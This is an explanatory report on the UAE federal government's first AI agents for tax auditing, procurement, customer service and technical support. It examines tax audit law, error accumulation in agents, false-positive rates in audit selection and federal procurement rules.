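# The UAE's first government AI agents: tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support

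## What the government launched on 20 May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched four AI agents, one each for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that uses other programs to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. The UAE government calls this technology "agentic AI". The four agents belong to the Agentic AI Project, a federal programme announced on 23 April 2026 that aims to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years.

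The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the largest. Each emirate has its own ruler and its own government for local matters such as municipal services and land. The federal government employs about 80,000 people and handles what the emirates have in common, including foreign policy, defence and federal taxes. The emirates also run their own AI programmes, which are separate from the federal project. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) described Abu Dhabi's, and *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (Saseendran) reported that Dubai had approved 93 agents for its own departments.

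The federal and emirate levels are easy to confuse because the same people hold posts at both. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is President of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is the federal prime minister and ruler of Dubai, which is why Dubai's media office publishes federal news. According to the Dubai Media Office's April announcement (*Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*), Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, leads the work on technology and data.

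### The retreat in Abu Dhabi

The government launched the agents at the Agentic AI Retreat, a meeting of more than 400 ministers, senior federal officials and media officials at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. Two days earlier, the prime minister had said the retreat's purpose was to develop "the full transformation strategy", according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed*. The Cabinet approved that strategy on 25 November, about six months after the agents were launched.

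Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid attended the retreat with Sheikh Mansour and Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, the interior minister. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, reproduces Sheikh Mohammed's statement, which covers the agents in half a sentence. He announced a "first cohort" for procurement, tax audit, "customer happiness" (the government's term for customer service and satisfaction with it) and technical support, and used the rest of the sentence to congratulate the graduates of a federal AI course. The rest of the programme consisted of speeches, workshops and demonstrations of ministry projects.

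The "first cohort" may not be the government's first AI agents. Al Gergawi told the same audience that his ministry was already running around 140 "Agentic AI assistants" on a platform called GovAI, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026). He didn't explain how the four new agents differ from those 140. The new agents may be more capable, or they may just be the first that the government presented as products for the whole federal government.

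ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, gave the most detailed figures of the day. It belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not the federal government, but its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, is also the federal minister of industry. Al Jaber reported that ADNOC was using more than 115 AI agents in areas such as human resources, finance, procurement and auditing. The company had trained 20,000 employees to build agents for their own jobs, and 3,000 of the resulting models were active. Use of agentic AI had reached 80 per cent over the previous 90 days.

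These numbers measure how widely ADNOC has spread the technology, not whether the agents' work was correct. The 80 per cent is also hard to interpret without a definition. It could be the share of trained employees who opened an agent at least once in three months, or the share who relied on one every day. Earlier figures are a little more informative. In The National's *Adnoc signs Microsoft deal to co-develop and deploy AI agents* (2025), the company counted more than 40,000 employees with AI training and over 70,000 working hours gained each month since it introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2023. That averages about an hour and three quarters per trained person per month.

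Al Jaber also announced the launch of ENERGYai, a platform that connects agents across ADNOC's energy business. However, *ADNOC’s agentic AI moment*, published by the Abu Dhabi energy conference ADIPEC, dates the launch to the conference's 2024 edition. It describes a 90-day trial and a multi-year contract worth US$340 million before wider use. ADNOC therefore had a head start of about a year and a half on the federal agents.

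### The four official descriptions

The official account has one sentence on each agent:

- The procurement agent supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing, the process of finding and choosing suppliers, to make it faster and more efficient.
- The tax auditing agent improves the verification of data and the review of tax matters, which officials expect to raise compliance, shorten audits and produce better outcomes.
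- The customer happiness agent gives "service agents", who are human employees, quick access to information so that they can respond faster.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technical teams to resolve system problems, so that digital services stay available.

In three of the four descriptions, the agent helps procurement teams, service employees or technical teams. The tax description mentions no people, only "data verification and tax review processes", so it is unclear whether the agent prepares material for an auditor or does part of the auditor's job. The technical support agent assists teams but also "manages IT services", which is the closest any of the descriptions comes to independent action.

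The programme's own language is much bolder. In April, Sheikh Mohammed described the goal as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and spoke of AI that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". Aletihad's 12 May progress report, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), describes models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". At the retreat, Al Gergawi compared agentic AI to an extra team member who carries out assigned work "exactly the way you want".

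Part of the gap may come from translation. The official Arabic term for agentic AI, used in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), literally means "assistant AI", and Dubai Chambers' *غرف دبي تشكل اللجنة التنفيذية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* prints the same Arabic phrase beside the English "Agentic AI". Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) translated the prime minister's post on X and called the agents "artificial intelligence assistants". The translation was evidently literal, since it also rendered customer happiness as "dealer happiness". The English word "agent" alone is therefore weak evidence of autonomy.

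Translation can't fully explain the strong phrases about independent decisions, because they also appear in official English. Most likely, the bold language describes what the programme is meant to become, and the modest language describes what existed in May. Another federal product supports this reading. The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources' *UAE Government launches HR AI Agent* says that the agent answers employees' questions "without human intervention". Officials are evidently willing to use such words about a particular product, but they did not use them about these four, although answering a question about leave is a much smaller matter than auditing a company. By August the emphasis on people had become a slogan. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes the line "Human leads, AI enables" from Huda Al Hashimi, the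 official in charge of the project's strategy work.

### How an AI agent works

Whether an agent assists or acts depends more on the software around its language model than on the model itself. By itself, a language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers place the model in a loop with a control program and tools, which are other programs such as a database search, an email system or a form.

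Suppose an employee reports that she can't open a shared folder. The control program sends the model the goal ("restore her access if she is entitled to it"), some instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, such as the account search. The control program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The account is active, so the model next requests the folder's list of permitted users. Her name is missing. The model then looks up her department, finds that the department has a right to the folder, requests that her name be added to the list, tests whether the folder opens and writes her a message. The model selects one step at a time, and its input each time includes everything so far. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete or when it reaches a limit the developers have set.

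A chatbot would have stopped after one reply. It might have explained well how to request access, but the employee would then have had to make the request herself. In *UAE's next AI leap*, Gokulan makes the same distinction between tools that respond to questions and systems that carry out tasks and coordinate several actions.

Scripted automation also acts, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, such as adding a name if the account is active and the department is on the list. A script does the same thing every time, so it is easy to test and audit. It fails when a case doesn't fit its rules, for example when an employee changed departments yesterday and two databases list different departments. An agent can examine the mismatch and try something else. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also allows a new kind of failure, because nobody set the steps beforehand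 and the agent may choose the wrong ones. It can also take different steps for the same request on different days.

The line between a search tool and an agent is not sharp, and the official sentence about the customer happiness agent could describe either. If the system only fetches a passage from a manual and shows it to an employee, it is closer to a search engine than to Al Gergawi's extra team member. If it searches several systems, compares the results and drafts a reply, it clearly fits the definition of an agent.

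What an agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning which tools the control program will run for it and with what rights. In the folder example, the developers could let the agent read the list of users but not change it. The agent would then recommend the change to a technician. The model and possibly its reasoning would be the same, but the technician could catch a mistake before it affected anyone.

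### How errors accumulate

Long tasks are harder for agents than short ones because each extra step adds another chance of error. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and each has a 99 per cent chance of going right regardless of what happens in the others. The chance that the first two both succeed is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, and the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, the chance that all 20 succeed falls to about 36 per cent, so nearly two in three tasks contain a mistake. In general, if each of n steps has a probability p of success, the chance of a faultless run is pⁿ.

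| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 98 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 82 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 36 per cent | 8 per cent |

The reliabilities in the table are illustrative and were not measured on any UAE system. At the scale of a government, even the better rows would leave many tasks with errors. If an agent got 99 per cent of steps right, about 1,800 of every 10,000 20-step tasks would contain an error. To get 99 per cent of such tasks entirely right, it could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

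This result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent, which does not hold for real agents. Mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that handles most cases well may make repeated mistakes in the few that contain, say, a badly scanned document. In the extreme case where all the mistakes fall in the same runs, an agent with 95 per cent reliability per step would complete 95 per cent of runs without error, however many steps there were. Agents can also detect and correct their own mistakes, because each result comes back to the model before the next step. If a check after every step caught and fixed four out of five mistakes, reliability per step would rise from 95 to 99 per cent, and the share of 20-step runs completed without error would rise from 36 to 82 per cent.

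Clustering also has a drawback, because a person who reviews a random sample of an agent's work may miss the one type of case it nearly always gets wrong. Some mistakes also produce no error message. If the agent misreads a figure at step 3, steps 4 to 20 can all run perfectly on the wrong figure, and the result will look as tidy as a correct one.

### What the official texts leave out

For these reasons, anyone judging the four agents would first need to know their permissions and error rates. The launch text omits both. It also omits who built the agents, which language model they use, which ministry or authority operates each one, how many employees have access, and the date any of them began handling real cases.

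The missing date makes the word "launched" ambiguous. The agents may have gone into daily use on 20 May, or officials may have shown them to an audience before a pilot. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*, a trade newsletter item written with disclosed AI assistance, described the event as a move to "live operational deployment". The official text has no such statement, and the short timeline gives some reason to doubt it. The launch came only 27 days after the April announcement. The interval was even shorter for tax. On 30 April, the finance minister directed the Federal Tax Authority (FTA), which collects and audits the federal taxes, to "begin preparations" for the new framework, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). Either work on a tax agent was well under way before the framework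 existed, or the government launched an early version 20 days later.

Later official statements fill few of these gaps. HiDubai Focus' *UAE Federal Tax Authority Harnesses AI to Overhaul Tax Services* reported that in June the FTA's director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, described the use of AI to analyse data, assess risk and process requests. He was describing AI introduced in phases across the whole authority, and did not separate out the work of any one agent. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into call centre* gives performance figures for customer service, but they cover that ministry's entire call centre, including human staff.

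The November announcements were the obvious occasion to report progress on the four agents launched in May. On 25 November the Cabinet approved the strategy for agentic AI together with FedAI, a shared federal platform for building and running agents. Al Bayan's account of the meeting does not mention the four agents. Two days later the government presented 17 companies and organisations as FedAI's first partners, and Gokulan's report does not connect any of them with the agents. The strategy includes a target of running at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure. This target bears on where such systems will keep their data in future, but does not show where the four agents kept theirs in May.

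A short description could give more detail. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, named ENERGYai's developer (AIQ, working with the technology companies G42 and Microsoft), the supplier of its models (OpenAI) and the number of agents planned for the first working version (five). Officials named the database the federal HR agent reads, the languages it works in and the channels employees can use to reach it. A few similar lines about the tax agent would clarify whether it can only read a company's records or can also act on them.

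## The tax auditing agent

The tax auditing agent presumably serves the Federal Tax Authority (FTA), since no other federal body audits taxes. The FTA administers excise tax on goods such as tobacco and sweetened drinks, a corporate tax on profits, and value added tax (VAT), which the UAE introduced in 2018. Corporate tax is still new, and the first filing season for businesses that use the calendar year ended on 30 September 2025, according to *From VAT to Corporate Tax* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal.

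The FTA has a large and growing number of businesses to check. In April 2026 it had 743,000 corporate tax registrants and 587,000 VAT registrants, according to maktoum.ae, up from about 710,000 and 573,000 earlier in the year, according to Dubai Media Office's *Maktoum bin Mohamed reviews Federal Tax Authority's development plans*. The two groups overlap, because a business can owe both taxes. Alvarez & Marsal count 93,000 FTA inspection visits in 2024, 135 per cent more than the year before. At that rate, the FTA would reach only one in eight corporate tax registrants a year, even if every visit were a full audit of a different business, which is unlikely.

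The finance minister, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, also chairs the FTA's board. On 30 April, he told the FTA to prepare for agentic AI and spoke of a system "making highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed" in all areas of financial management, while staff would concentrate on planning, oversight and innovation. Three weeks later, the official description of the agent covered only verifying data and reviewing tax matters.

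### An audit step by step

The Tax Procedures Law, available in English as the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022* (2022), governs federal tax audits. Its Executive Regulation, the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision No. (74) of 2023* (2023), sets out the detailed procedure. Both changed in 2026, the law on 1 January and the regulation on 1 April. The changes mostly concern refunds, time limits and document handling, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance to implement amendments to the Tax Procedures Law* (2025) and *Ministry of Finance announces amendments to Tax Procedures Executive Regulations* (2026). An audit still has the same five steps: selection, notice, examination, findings and assessment.

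The law defines a tax auditor as "any employee of the Authority appointed to conduct a Tax Audit", so an AI agent can't be one. But an auditor can use software, and the definition doesn't limit how much of the work the software does. The official description of the agent doesn't name any of the five steps, so everything below about what an agent could do is inference from the rules.

Under the Executive Regulation, the FTA must consider four things before it decides to audit someone: whether the audit is necessary to protect the integrity of the tax system, the person's responsibility to comply, the revenue it expects to collect, and the burden on both sides. The decision is at the FTA's "sole discretion", and nobody may challenge it. In practice the FTA selects mainly by risk. Fiscal Solutions' *Handling FTA Audits in the UAE*, a trade summary, lists typical triggers, such as unusually large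 refund claims, losses that competitors don't share, late filings and reports from whistleblowers.

Alvarez & Marsal give the example of a business whose VAT return shows AED 120 million (about US$33 million) in taxable sales while its corporate tax return shows revenue of AED 100 million. Ordinary software can find this gap by subtraction, but explaining it is harder. Suppose the business sold old machinery for AED 12 million and took AED 8 million in advance payments. Both amounts can count for VAT that year without counting as revenue in the accounts, so the gap may not be an error. An agent could look for these explanations in the file, or ask the business for them, before the FTA decides whether to audit. "Data verification" could cover this work, but the official description does not mention choosing whom to audit.

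The FTA must notify a business at least ten business days before auditing it. In some cases, such as when there are serious grounds to suspect tax evasion, an auditor may arrive unannounced and may close the premises for up to 72 hours. This requires written consent from the FTA's director-general or someone acting on his behalf, and entering a home also requires a permit from the public prosecution. An agent could draft the ordinary notice, fill in the case details and send it through the FTA's electronic system, which the regulation allows.

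Sending an audit notice is risky to automate because the notice has two legal effects. The first is to increase the penalty for unpaid tax. Under rules in force since 14 April 2026, a business that reports its own mistake pays a penalty of 1 per cent of the missing tax per month. After an audit notice, it also pays a fixed 15 per cent. On AED 100,000 of unpaid tax, Alvarez & Marsal calculate a penalty of AED 6,000 for a business that reports the mistake after six months, and AED 21,000 if the FTA finds it in an audit at the same point.

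The second effect is on time limits. The FTA normally has five years from the end of a tax period to audit it. If it gives notice within those five years, it has four years from the notice to finish. The limit is 15 years for tax evasion and for failure to register. Since January, an exception has also given the FTA two years from any refund claim made in the fifth year, as Hadef & Partners' *Tax Procedures Law recent amendments* explains. An agent could usefully track all these deadlines. If it could also send notices without approval, it could keep thousands of old tax periods open at almost no cost to the FTA.

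The examination itself fits the official description best. The FTA may inspect premises, documents, electronic records and accounting systems, and an auditor may take copies or originals. According to Fiscal Solutions, auditors may work remotely (a desk audit), at the business (a field audit) or both. In a desk audit of a VAT return, an agent might match each purchase in the ledger to an invoice, check the supplier's registration number, compare the payment with a bank statement and list any mismatches. It would have to work in both Arabic and English, because the law makes Arabic the standard language for tax records but lets the FTA accept English ones.

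An agent would help least in a field audit, because software can't inspect a warehouse or check its stock against the books. It might still benefit the business being audited, because if an agent can read seized records in a day, the FTA has less reason to keep them for months. Since April, the FTA has been able to extend the period for which it keeps seized documents and assets, provided it notifies the owner where possible, according to DLA Piper's *UAE issues amendments to the Executive Regulations of the Tax Procedures Law* (2026). The new rules set no maximum extension, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UAE updates tax procedures* (2026).

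After the examination, the FTA has 10 business days to notify the business of the results. An agent could draft the findings and attach the supporting documents, work that would plausibly fall under "tax review". The business then has 20 business days to request the documents and data behind the tax calculation, but the FTA doesn't have to release material that would reveal its internal correspondence or decisions. That exception could well cover an agent's risk score and the record of which steps it took and why. A business might then receive the invoices that the agent relied on without learning that an agent had picked them, or which other invoices it had ignored.

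The last step is the assessment, the formal decision on how much tax the business owes. The authority must give reasons for it and notify the business of it within ten business days. The Tax Procedures Law calls the assessment a decision of the authority and does not name an official who must make it, so the law is less clear about a human role here than in the examination. An agent could calculate the amount and write the reasons, and an employee could approve them with a click. An employee who had to approve many assessments in a day might not check each case properly.

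Errors at this point are expensive because the taxpayer has to prove that its return is accurate, except in cases of evasion, where the FTA has the burden of proof. The amount also becomes a payable debt once the FTA has notified the business, although the business can seek a review and later appeal. Where the FTA can't determine the actual tax, the law allows it to issue an estimated assessment. The FTA should avoid using an agent for these, since estimates from incomplete data produced the unlawful debts in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme.

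Since January, the FTA has been able to issue directions on how tax law applies to particular transactions, and these bind both taxpayers and the FTA itself. The directions may help an agent with the legal side of a review. A language model may interpret a general rule differently from one case to the next. Including a binding direction in its instructions gives it a more specific text to apply, which an auditor can also use to check its answer.

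### The data

EmaraTax, the FTA's online platform for registration, returns, payments and refunds, already holds most of the data an agent could check. Businesses report this data themselves, so checking it for consistency can reveal mistakes but not false reporting that is consistent across records. For example, if a shop leaves half its cash sales out of its VAT return, corporate tax return and ledger, the three will still match.

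Data from outside the business is more useful against this kind of evasion. Bodies that issue trade licences must notify the FTA within 20 business days of issuing or renewing one, and provide the business's address, its activities and details of its owners, partners and directors. An agent could use this information to find businesses that never registered for tax, or several small companies with the same owner. In its April report, the FTA said work on electronic links to other bodies was still under way. Some links already start a process without a form. According to HiDubai Focus, when a UAE national finishes building a home, the completion certificate triggers a VAT refund request, which the owner completes electronically.

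E-invoicing will add much more data. Businesses will exchange invoices as structured data, with separate fields for details such as the seller, the amount and the tax, instead of as paper or PDF files. The UAE's model has five "corners": the seller, the seller's service provider, the buyer's service provider, the buyer and the Federal Tax Authority (FTA). The seller's provider checks the invoice and sends it to the buyer's provider, and the tax data also goes to the FTA. The FTA will receive details of individual transactions almost in real time, according to Deloitte's *UAE Ministry of Finance updates the tax procedures and administrative penalties*.

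A company that buys goods for AED 100,000 pays another AED 5,000 in VAT at the UAE's 5 per cent rate. The company can normally claim the AED 5,000 back, and the supplier has to pay the same amount to the FTA. Today the FTA sees only totals in the two companies' returns, so an auditor has to request the invoice to check the claim. With e-invoicing, the FTA can compare the claim with the supplier's own record. A simple program can do this for millions of invoices, more cheaply and predictably than an AI agent. The agent would be more useful for the remaining cases, such as when a supplier cancelled the invoice by email or recorded the sale under another company's name.

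The agent can't have had much of this data when officials launched it. Ministerial Decision No. 244 of 2025 set 1 July 2026 as the start of the pilot phase, which Gokulan covered in *UAE begins e-invoicing trial as companies prepare for major digital shift*. The later dates below come from Varghese's *UAE scraps e-invoicing pre-approval ahead of October deadline* and *UAE eases e-invoicing rules*.

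| Date | Stage of e-invoicing |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Pilot phase begins |
| 30 October 2026 | Deadline for businesses to appoint an accredited service provider |
| January 2027 | Mandatory use begins, with larger businesses |
| 1 July 2027 | Mandatory use begins for smaller businesses |
| 1 October 2027 | Mandatory use begins for government entities |
| End of December 2028 | Temporary exclusion of transactions within tax groups ends |

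On 19 October the finance ministry announced several concessions to businesses. One was an exclusion for tax groups, according to the state news agency's account in Al Bayan. A tax group is a set of companies that the FTA treats as one taxpayer, so auditors probably lose little information about how much tax the group owes. The ministry also dropped the requirement to store invoice data inside the UAE, although businesses must still produce it on request.

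Another concession could cause trouble for automated checks. Businesses no longer have to tell the FTA within two business days when their invoicing system fails. A failure can leave a gap between the invoices the FTA has received and the sales or purchases in a tax return. Without notice of the failure, an agent might mistake the gap for a false claim. The FTA could avoid this by having the agent first ask the business or its service provider about missing invoices.

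### How many flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the businesses it flags if few businesses have done anything wrong. If 2 per cent of the 743,000 corporate tax registrants were seriously non-compliant, that would be 14,860 businesses. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 728,140 would produce 13,374 correct flags and 36,407 wrong ones, known as false positives. Only about 27 per cent of its flags would be right.

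These rates are invented because the FTA has not published the real ones, but the same formula applies to any rates. If a share p of businesses is non-compliant, and the detector catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flags that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Because 1 − p is much larger than p, the result depends mostly on f. The next table holds p and d fixed and varies f.

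| Compliant businesses wrongly flagged | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 72,814 | 86,188 | 16 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 36,407 | 49,781 | 27 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 7,281 | 20,655 | 65 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 3,641 | 17,015 | 79 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 728 | 14,102 | 95 per cent |

Catching more of the non-compliant businesses would help much less. If the detector found all 14,860 of them and still wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, the share of correct flags would rise only from 27 to 29 per cent. That share also depends heavily on how many businesses are assumed to break the rules. If 10 per cent were non-compliant instead of 2 per cent, about two in three of the original detector's flags would be correct.

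The table is also somewhat optimistic, because developers usually reduce false flags by making a detector flag fewer businesses, which means it also misses more non-compliant ones. If lowering the rate of wrong flags to 1 per cent also lowered the share of non-compliant businesses caught from 90 to 60 per cent, the detector would flag 8,916 businesses correctly and 7,281 wrongly. Its flags would be right 55 per cent of the time, and it would miss 5,944 non-compliant businesses instead of 1,486.

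A second check can improve this trade-off, and may be the best use for an agent in selection. Suppose an agent reads each of the 49,781 files the first detector flagged. If it clears four out of five false flags and keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones, about 12,700 correct and 7,300 false flags remain, and the share of correct flags rises from 27 to 64 per cent. A human team could do the same, but reading 50,000 files would take a long time. The gain would be smaller if the agent read the same faulty data as the detector and repeated its mistakes.

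A mistaken flag does limited harm if an employee dismisses it after a few minutes. It does more harm if it leads automatically to an audit, because the business then has to produce records, pay its advisers and prove that its return was right. The business also can't challenge the decision to audit it. The share of flags that lead to an audit therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

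The FTA would have to audit some businesses at random to measure that accuracy. If it audits only the businesses a system has flagged, it learns how many flags were wrong but not how many non-compliant businesses the system missed. It may also train the next version on those results, which would lead the system to flag more of the same kinds of business. Alvarez & Marsal describe the FTA's audits as driven by risk but note that it keeps the right to conduct random ones. Even a few thousand random audits a year would give the FTA a rough estimate of how common serious non-compliance is, which could replace the 2 per cent used in the example.

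### What US audits show about the choice of target

A selection system's errors may also affect some groups more than others. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in the United States in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. The researchers therefore used names and places of residence to estimate how likely each taxpayer was to be Black. Because such estimates are imprecise, they calculated a lower and an upper limit for the difference in audit rates. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

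Audit rates were low for both groups. In the 2023 version of the study, the rate was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for other taxpayers, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. Combined with the ratios, this implies that the IRS audited about 12 to 16 in every 1,000 Black taxpayers and about 3 to 4 in every 1,000 others.

Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount above the tax a person owes. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reported from the 2023 version, which used 2014 data, that Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of the claims but received 43 per cent of the audits of claimants. By these figures, a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely as another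 claimant to be audited. A general policy of auditing the poor can't explain this gap, because everyone compared claimed the same benefit for low earners.

Elzayn and colleagues trace the gap among claimants largely to the IRS's policy of giving priority to detecting excessive claims for refundable credits over other kinds of non-compliance. They then modelled an algorithm that looked for the largest total of underreported tax while auditing the same number of claimants. It would have selected a smaller share of Black taxpayers. More audits would have dealt with business income and deductions, and fewer with whether a claimant's children qualified. The audits would have uncovered more non-compliance, but each would have cost more.

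Suppose one tax return has an 80 per cent chance of containing an error worth AED 2,000, and another has a 30 per cent chance of containing an error worth AED 50,000. A system designed to be right as often as possible would pick the first return. A system designed to recover the most tax would pick the second, because the expected error there is AED 15,000, compared with AED 1,600 in the first. Both systems may predict well, but they send auditors to different taxpayers because officials gave them different targets.

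The US numbers do not apply to the UAE, which has no personal income tax and no such credit. Businesses register for its corporate tax and VAT, so many audits would be of companies rather than households. The IRS algorithm was also not an AI agent, so the study provides no evidence about how well agents read tax records or how often they make mistakes.

The choice of target matters for the FTA too. If it told a system to look mainly for large VAT refund claims, exporters would probably face more audits than other businesses. They charge no VAT on most exports but pay it on their purchases, so they regularly make legitimate refund claims. New companies with high start-up costs would be in a similar position. A system that looked for cheap, quick audits would tend to pick small firms with simple books. The four considerations in the Executive Regulation include expected revenue and administrative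 burden, but the regulation has no rule for weighing one against the other. Whoever sets up a selection system has to decide how to weigh them when turning the considerations into a formula or instructions.

Agents could improve this trade-off. Complex audits are expensive largely because trained people have to read so many records. If an agent did much of the reading, the FTA could do more audits of large companies with complicated accounts, where a single error may be worth more than hundreds of small ones. This benefit depends on the agent being accurate on complicated files, where it has the most chances to go wrong because the work takes so many steps.

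Leaving sensitive information out of the system would not by itself prevent unequal treatment. The IRS selected audits without data on race, and the racial gap arose anyway. In the UAE, where most residents are foreign citizens, owners' names, business activities and addresses could all correlate with nationality. The FTA could compare audit rates, and the share of audits that find nothing, across nationalities, industries and company sizes. It already has the data, which outside researchers would need its permission to use.

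### What the FTA has reported so far

The FTA was working on AI before the federal project began. At the meeting that Dubai Media Office reported earlier in 2026, the FTA's board reviewed an AI strategy and the minister asked for wider use of AI in tax services. In June, according to HiDubai Focus, Al Mulla described a path from proof of concept to full operation for the FTA's AI, but he didn't say how far along the auditing agent was.

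The FTA's published results concern refunds. The same June account puts the average processing time for a tourist's VAT refund at one minute and ten seconds in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports about AED 3.72 billion in VAT refunds to UAE nationals who built homes, from the start of that service to the end of March. Both figures predate the agent's launch. In October the FTA presented an AI-powered platform that pays tourists' refunds within one business day, as Varghese reported in *UAE tourist VAT refunds cut to one business day*.

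Refunds are much easier to automate than audits. A tourist's claim involves a few receipts and a departure, and the tourist wants the process to succeed. In an audit, the records may run to thousands of pages, the business may have reasons to hide some of them, and the correct answer may depend on a disputed reading of the law. Fast refund processing is therefore little evidence of how well an agent would handle audits. Speed would also be a poor measure of the auditing agent, because an agent can shorten an audit by overlooking things. Better measures would be the share of its flags that auditors confirm, the errors it misses in files that auditors check independently, and how often the FTA later has to reduce an assessment the agent helped prepare.

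## The procurement agent

The procurement agent joins a purchasing process that is already mostly electronic. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Digital Procurement Platform* page describes a shared website, which the ministry launched in 2021, where federal bodies announce tenders, receive bids and rate suppliers. The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2023 On Procurement in the Federal Government* (2023) sets the rules, and the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (122) of 2024* (2024) adds the detailed procedure. The law doesn't apply to the armed forces, construction projects or medicines, among other things, so the agent may have no part in some of the government's largest contracts.

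### How a federal body buys something

Suppose a ministry wants a company to digitise its paper archive. The department that needs the work submits a purchase request on the platform. The ministry's procurement unit then checks the Federal Procurement Catalogue, a list of products and services whose prices the finance ministry has already agreed with suppliers. If the catalogue includes a suitable service, the unit compares the listed suppliers on technical merit and places an order.

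Otherwise the normal method is a public tender, open to every supplier registered and accepted on the platform. For work that needs special skills or financial strength, the ministry may hold a limited tender among suppliers that have already passed a check. It may also contract directly with one supplier, but only if it justifies this in writing, and it can't use poor planning as the justification.

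For a tender, the procurement unit sets out the timetable, the evaluation criteria and the risks. The announcement must include the specifications and the weight of each criterion. Suppliers get 15 business days to respond, which the ministry can extend to 30. When the ministry answers one supplier's question, it sends the answer to all of them. Staff then score the technical and financial offers using only the announced criteria, and negotiate where the rules require or allow it.

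The procurement unit recommends a winner. Employees listed in the Delegation of Authority Matrix, the finance ministry's table of who may approve what, must approve the award, and a procurement committee reviews the larger ones. No one may approve a step they started. After the award, the ministry has 10 business days to send a standard contract, the supplier has 15 to sign it, and the ministry has another 15 to return its own signed copy. Once the work is done, the system compares the order, the record of receipt and the invoice, and the ministry pays on the terms in the contract.

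Losing suppliers must file a grievance within five business days, but the ministry has ten business days to answer a request for its reasons. A supplier may therefore have to complain before it knows why it lost. An agent could help by drafting an explanation for every bidder right after the evaluation, so that the ministry can send it with the result.

### Where the agent fits

The agent's official task is to support procurement teams and streamline "sourcing", a broad term in federal purchasing. In the finance ministry's earlier Arabic procurement manual, the chapter on sourcing covers collecting requirements, requests for proposals, negotiation, electronic auctions and the award. The agent could be anything from a search tool for the supplier list to a system that prepares award recommendations. It probably doesn't pay invoices, because the manual covers contracts and payment in separate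 chapters.

The agent can't lawfully approve an award, because the matrix gives that power to employees. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reported on 8 December that a newer federal decree-law also requires human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures.

An agent could weaken the ban on one person starting and approving the same step. If it scores the bids for the procurement unit and then summarises them for the official who approves the award, two people sign but both rely on one analysis. To check that analysis, the official would need to see at least some of the original bids, or a comparison that someone made without the agent.

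### From 60 days to six minutes

The UAE finance ministry's best-known figure for faster purchasing, a reduction from 60 days to six minutes, predates the agent by more than two years. In *Ministry of Finance Launches Expanded Digital Procurement Platform Catalogue* (2024), the ministry attributed the reduction to buying from the catalogue, which also cut the number of steps from 11 to three. A year later, in *Ministry of Finance Launches the Procurement Federal Procedures Guide* (2025), it repeated the time saving for the platform in general.

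By 2026 the 75 per cent figure meant something different. *Ministry of Finance Wins Procurement Excellence Award at the World Procurement Awards*, a ministry release republished by Mid-East.Info, describes a 75 per cent reduction in "procurement cycle times" and credits a single "AI-powered system" used by more than 50 federal bodies. It doesn't identify the AI, and none of the three releases explains which purchases the ministry timed or when it started and stopped timing them.

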